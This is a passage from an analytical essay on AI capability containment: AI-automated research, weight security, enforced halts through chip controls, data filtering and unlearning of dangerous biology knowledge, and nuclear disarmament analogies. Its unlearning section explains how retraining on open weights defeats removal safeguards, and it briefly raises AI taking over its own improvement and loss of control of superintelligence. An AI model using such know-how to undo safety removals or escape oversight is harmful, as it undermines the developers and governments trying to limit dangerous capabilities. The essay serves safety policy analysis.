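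If tacit knowledge mainly saves money on failed runs, as Cottier found with GPT-3, a model with sound experimental judgement should reduce the budget a new developer needs. Researchers could measure the reduction by giving matched teams the same chips and having them reproduce an older model, some with AI help and some without, much as Hong and colleagues did with novices in biology.

### Quick tests and long training runs

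All these benchmarks give results quickly, so an agent can try thousands of ideas in a speedrun. A developer cannot repeat a frontier training run that takes weeks or months, and Meta's logbook for OPT-175B shows engineers making decisions they had little chance to test. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods its agents found would work in larger models.

Anthropic got a similar result when it studied a problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost through weak supervision. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

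Some small-scale discoveries do carry over to large models. The third speedrun record introduced Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights during training, which Moonshot and Z.ai later used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. People invented Muon, but agents now search for the same kind of improvement. AI has also helped diagnose failures in large systems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. The company says this would normally have taken two to three days. This is a single favourable example from the company that sells Claude, but it involved a real system and the kind of troubleshooting recorded in much of Meta's logbook.

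Choosing what to try is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had several models suggest the next step. A Claude model given the outcome of the work rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5, the best model the previous November, scored 51 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

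### Chips, data and organisation

The agents in PostTrainBench started with base models that other companies had paid to train. Their own work needed one chip for ten hours, which costs about $30. Prime Intellect's May experiment would have cost about $42,000 at $3 a chip-hour. At the same price, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $200 million, because it would take about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under that 10^26 limit.

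A model's advice doesn't supply that money, or the data and organisation needed to spend it well, so a student with a copy of Kimi K3 won't be building a frontier model soon. The advice is most useful to a company or government that already has chips but lacks experienced staff.

AI may also reduce the number of people a project has to recruit and coordinate. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000. But it also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

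### The models that stay inside

A company has good reason to keep its best research model to itself because, as AI Frontiers suggests, releasing it could help competitors catch up. If the leading companies do this, outsiders will have to work with weaker models.

This protects a company's lead better than it contains a capability. Suppose a rival would need six months to reproduce a dangerous capability on its own, but models it can buy or download let it work 1.5 times as fast (invented figures). It would then need four months. The leader may use a better internal model to move much further ahead during that time, but the dangerous capability still stops being exclusive two months sooner. Outsiders' tools are also not far behind. Anthropic sells access to Fable 5, the best model in Prime Intellect's experiment, and on Qwen3-4B the open-weight Kimi K3 was less than a point behind Claude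 Opus 4.8.

### Skills that people stop using

Heavy reliance on AI could also weaken its users' skills. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) summarises a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They used Claude for about 60 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and some worried that their skills were atrophying. In 2026 one employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". Another felt useless on days when everything worked, but realised on days when everything broke that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

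A third employee missed the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a program to run. Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything in return, but each question it answers is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Collins found that the TEA laser spread through this sort of contact. If junior researchers take their questions to a model, they may get better answers but learn less of what their senior colleagues know, and those colleagues may never find out what the juniors have misunderstood.

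None of this measures a loss of skill. Developers have overestimated how much AI speeds them up, and they could be equally wrong about how much they have forgotten. Someone who no longer writes code may also become better at designing experiments or reviewing results. A company could measure any loss by having its engineers do some tasks without AI every few months and tracking the results. But the worry does have precedents in Fogbank and in the overconfidence of younger bomb designers during the 1958 pause in testing.

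If skills do fade, a company's ability to build models will depend more on its models and less on its people. An employee who left would take less useful knowledge to a rival, but the model weights would be more valuable to a thief. A company that lost its models might no longer have enough people who could train new ones without AI help.

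## Proposals to halt, remove or forget a capability

Withholding a model can at best delay other developers, and some proposals aim for more. Governments could stop everyone from building more dangerous models, or developers could build models that lack a dangerous skill. A society could also dismantle the whole system that produces dangerous models, as Ritchie proposes for nuclear weapons.

### What an enforced halt would restrict

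*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They argue that limits on training may be enough if nobody has yet built a dangerous model, but that once one exists, governments must also control who runs and modifies it.

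Most of the proposed measures concern chips. Governments would track shipments, gather AI chips in a small number of registered data centres, inspect those centres and cap the computation a training run may use. To slow the spread of better methods, they would ban some research on algorithms, monitor researchers' computers and track where leading researchers work, in case any joined a secret project. They would also require companies to protect their weights, and restrict the open release of high-risk models.

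Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the technology for each measure is:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Shutting chip factories in a way that rivals can verify | High |
| Limiting the open release of models | High |
| Tracking key researchers | High |
| Protecting weights and algorithmic secrets | Medium |
| Banning research that makes algorithms more efficient | Medium |
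| Monitoring chips through features built into them | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low |
| Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses | Low |

A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains. Tracking researchers is technically easy, but few democracies would readily agree to it.

The simplest plan in the paper is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories make them, and these are so large, expensive and fragile that a rival state could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check whether one had closed. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips.

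That now looks optimistic. They expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a moratorium that starts late would leave far more chips in use. It would not remove the chips that companies already own. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than 10^26 operations, which 100,000 chips could do in about a month at the speed assumed earlier.

### What a halt assumes about secrecy

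An enforced halt would still depend on containing the models that already exist, which companies have struggled to do. Barnett and colleagues call limits on access to models essential for most of the plans they compare, because controlling models may become impossible once they have spread. They hope to exempt home computers from the controls, but only if advanced models have not spread widely and dangerous work still takes a lot of computation.

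Published methods are also a problem. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 operations while methods became three times as efficient each year, the lower of the estimates given earlier. To stop the best permitted model from improving, inspectors would have to keep lowering the cap:

cap after t years = 10^26 / 3^t.

After five years the cap would be about 4 × 10^23 operations, not much more than it took to train GPT-3. At $3 a chip-hour, a training run at the cap would cost less than $1 million instead of about $200 million, so inspectors would have many more possible violators to watch. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues consider restricting research as well as hardware, although research restrictions are much harder to verify than the closure of a factory. Progress would probably slow during a halt anyway, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

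### Removing the skill from the model

A developer can try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to remove the skill afterwards, which is called machine unlearning. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The same paper cites studies suggesting that many unlearning methods mainly stop a model from expressing knowledge it still has.

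Filtering avoids that problem because the model is never trained on the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest public experiment on filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and drew up a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

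The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. On the version of the test that left the least room for guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not suffer. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand.

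O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further than filtering by teaching the models false biology, but the attempt failed. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite scientific documents with errors in them, then mixed the results into the training data. The altered documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because even wrong biology familiarised them with the subject.

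In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success by combining filtering with a form of unlearning during training. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. For a model with about a billion weights, restoring its ability to predict medical text took 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone, and nearly 14 times as much as after a standard unlearning method. For a model a ninth of that size, it took only three times as much as after filtering alone. The improvement with size is encouraging, but even the larger model is tiny by current standards.

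All these protections are fragile once the weights are public, because anyone can keep training the model until the protections fail. Even the extra retraining in Glarou and Jaggi's best result was very little compared with the original training.

Removal can also damage useful knowledge, and the usual tests may not detect the damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that researchers often check for side effects using a broad general-knowledge test with few questions about microbiology or computer security. A model could forget a lot of safe microbiology and still score well. Glarou and Jaggi tested biology separately and found that their method harmed it less than it harmed medicine, but more than it harmed other subjects.

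A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A technique applied after training could prevent this, so the two work better together. The researchers add that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a project that requires choosing between many papers and combining them. For a closed-weight model, the limitation could be useful, because the developer could let trusted users connect the model to a library of the missing material.

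Skills are harder to filter than facts. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well on attitudes such as a willingness to refuse harmful requests. They leave open whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computer systems from knowledge of how to defend them. Filtering GLM-5.3's training text would not have stopped it from learning to build exploits through practice. One developer's filtering also has no effect on models from developers that don't filter their data.

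### Dismantling the whole system

Ritchie observes that a nuclear arsenal lasts only if a state keeps funding it, training recruits, refurbishing weapons and persuading politicians that it matters. He divides the elements that sustain it into materials, competencies, institutions and meanings, which are people's beliefs about what the weapons are for. He also borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but these elements survive, and strong decline, in which they have broken down so far that rebuilding them is very hard.

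His main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons and officers had less reason to make a career in them. The closure of a plant at Rocky Flats all but forced the country to stop making one type of warhead, and safety violations shut down uranium processing at Oak Ridge for several years. Nobody had decided to disarm, and the government eventually reversed the decline at great expense.

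Nuclear testing shows how a capability can fade even when a government tries to preserve it. From 1993 the US weapons laboratories had to be able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months. They kept staff at the Nevada site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. Yet Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory concluded in 2021 that the country would struggle to meet that deadline. A retired Los Alamos manager said testing "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". The Department of Energy was more optimistic in 2017, when it planned on six to ten months for a simple test.

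Ritchie wants disarmament to deliberately push all four elements into strong decline. The closest precedent is American aid to the former Soviet states, which paid for dismantling weapons and helped weapons designers find civilian work. A related deal turned uranium from warheads into reactor fuel. He accepts that these measures cannot guarantee permanent disarmament, since a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons if it ignored the cost. He thinks the most lasting protection would be a stigma like the one now attached to slavery and chemical warfare.

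Ritchie does not discuss AI, but under his framework a comparable programme would require governments to close chip factories and large data centres, find other work for the researchers, and replace the companies with inspectorates. Governments would also have to overcome the belief that whoever leads in AI will dominate. Ritchie notes that a country with nuclear power stations could rearm more easily than one without. AI development has an even larger civilian industry around it, because the same chips and skills serve many harmless purposes.

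### The conditions for uninvention, applied to AI

A technology is uninvented, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, only if people stop practising it and no one succeeds them. Reinventing it would be harder if records were also lost and materials were scarce.

A halt could end training runs on tens of thousands of chips, and the people who manage those runs might lose their practical skill, as nuclear weapon designers did when testing stopped. But students and companies train small models all the time, and building one to forecast the weather, for example, uses many of the same skills. To prevent such practice, governments would have to ban most machine learning, which is far more than advocates of a halt usually want.

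If the people who have a capability trained no successors, universities would still teach the subject for its other uses. Open-weight models also hold some practical knowledge of how to train models, so a beginner fifty years from now might learn from a saved model even if every experienced person had died.

The government had few records of how it had made Fogbank, but the methods behind GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 are in papers that people have copied all over the world, and Meta's logbook records much of the troubleshooting. Companies could still lose their unpublished methods if they closed, deleted their files and dispersed their staff. But judging by how quickly others matched o1, well-equipped teams would rediscover many of these methods in months.

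A model's weight file can be copied perfectly, and it stays usable indefinitely if someone periodically moves it to new storage and has the software and hardware to run it. This has no nuclear equivalent, since warheads age and owning one does not give a state a second.

**Scarce materials.** Chips come closest to meeting this condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares them to uranium, control of which let states enforce rules and negotiate treaties. Advanced chip factories are far more conspicuous than the small centrifuge plants that Kemp describes, so chips are easier to control in that respect. But companies have already spread AI chips around the world, and better algorithms keep reducing how many a given capability needs. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen that quickly.

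### Forgetting a model and never building the next one

To forget a capability that exists in a public weight file, every holder would have to delete every copy. If n people hold the file and each deletes it with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance that no copy survives = q^n.

If each holder of a model had a 99 per cent chance of deleting their copy (an invented figure), the chance that every copy disappears would be about 90 per cent with ten holders and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000. This assumes that holders decide independently. In practice, one law could persuade many of them at once, but no law reaches everyone. Governments might therefore be able to erase a model that only a few companies have, but they have no realistic way to erase GLM-5.3.

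Chip controls would do little to stop people from running a model that fits on ten chips, because no inspector could account for every group of ten. But at the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take those ten chips about 800 years. A shortage of chips is therefore a much greater obstacle to building a new frontier model than to running an old one. Governments could conceivably prevent the development of a new capability for as long as they could prevent large training runs and better methods did not allow small runs to produce it.

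### The argument for a halt

This difference supports the advocates' best argument, which is that a model nobody has trained has no weights to steal and no outputs to distil, so preventing it avoids the containment problem. Barnett and colleagues add that regulating dangerous AI after companies have deployed it will take much more invasive measures and may not work. Andrea Miotti, who helped write a plan for a two-decade ban on superintelligence, similarly argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for "another warning shot".

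Superintelligence usually means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government that lost control of such a system would endanger its own citizens along with everyone else, so rival governments could each have a selfish reason to stop developing one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why those who want the United States to win the AI race assume that the country would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

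Political interest in slowing AI development grew sharply in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Eleven days later, American lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

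The companies are asking for much less than a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that under his proposal "progress will still seem fast". His principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include placing outside evaluators inside companies and setting a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such rules might give defenders more time, but AI would still develop dangerous capabilities.

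### The argument against a halt

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments want AI's military advantages too much for voluntary pauses to work. They propose deterrence instead, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. This accounts for competition between states better than a voluntary pause does, but a state can only sabotage a project it knows about, and cheaper training makes projects easier to hide. Sabotage could also start a conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

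The most common objection is that China would benefit. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this argument. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The objection is strong against one country stopping alone, but weaker against a halt that both countries can verify, which is what Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

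A halt would also lead to more deaths if AI would otherwise have cured diseases sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Barnett and colleagues accept that a halt would delay some benefits, though they think specialised AI systems could still provide many of them. They also admit that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. A government that can monitor every large data centre and the movements of leading researchers could abuse that power. A halt lasting decades would also have to continue through many changes of government.

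Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe global competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as more immediate obstacles. They note that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that the companies' proposals depend on others doing the same.

A halt would also leave existing models available. Criminals could keep using GLM-5.3, while defenders might have to do without better models that would have helped them find flaws before attackers do. Advocates of a halt could reply that the next models would help attackers too. Whether a halt would help attackers or defenders more probably depends on the field, since software owners can repair a flaw in days or weeks, but nobody can make people immune to a new virus that quickly.
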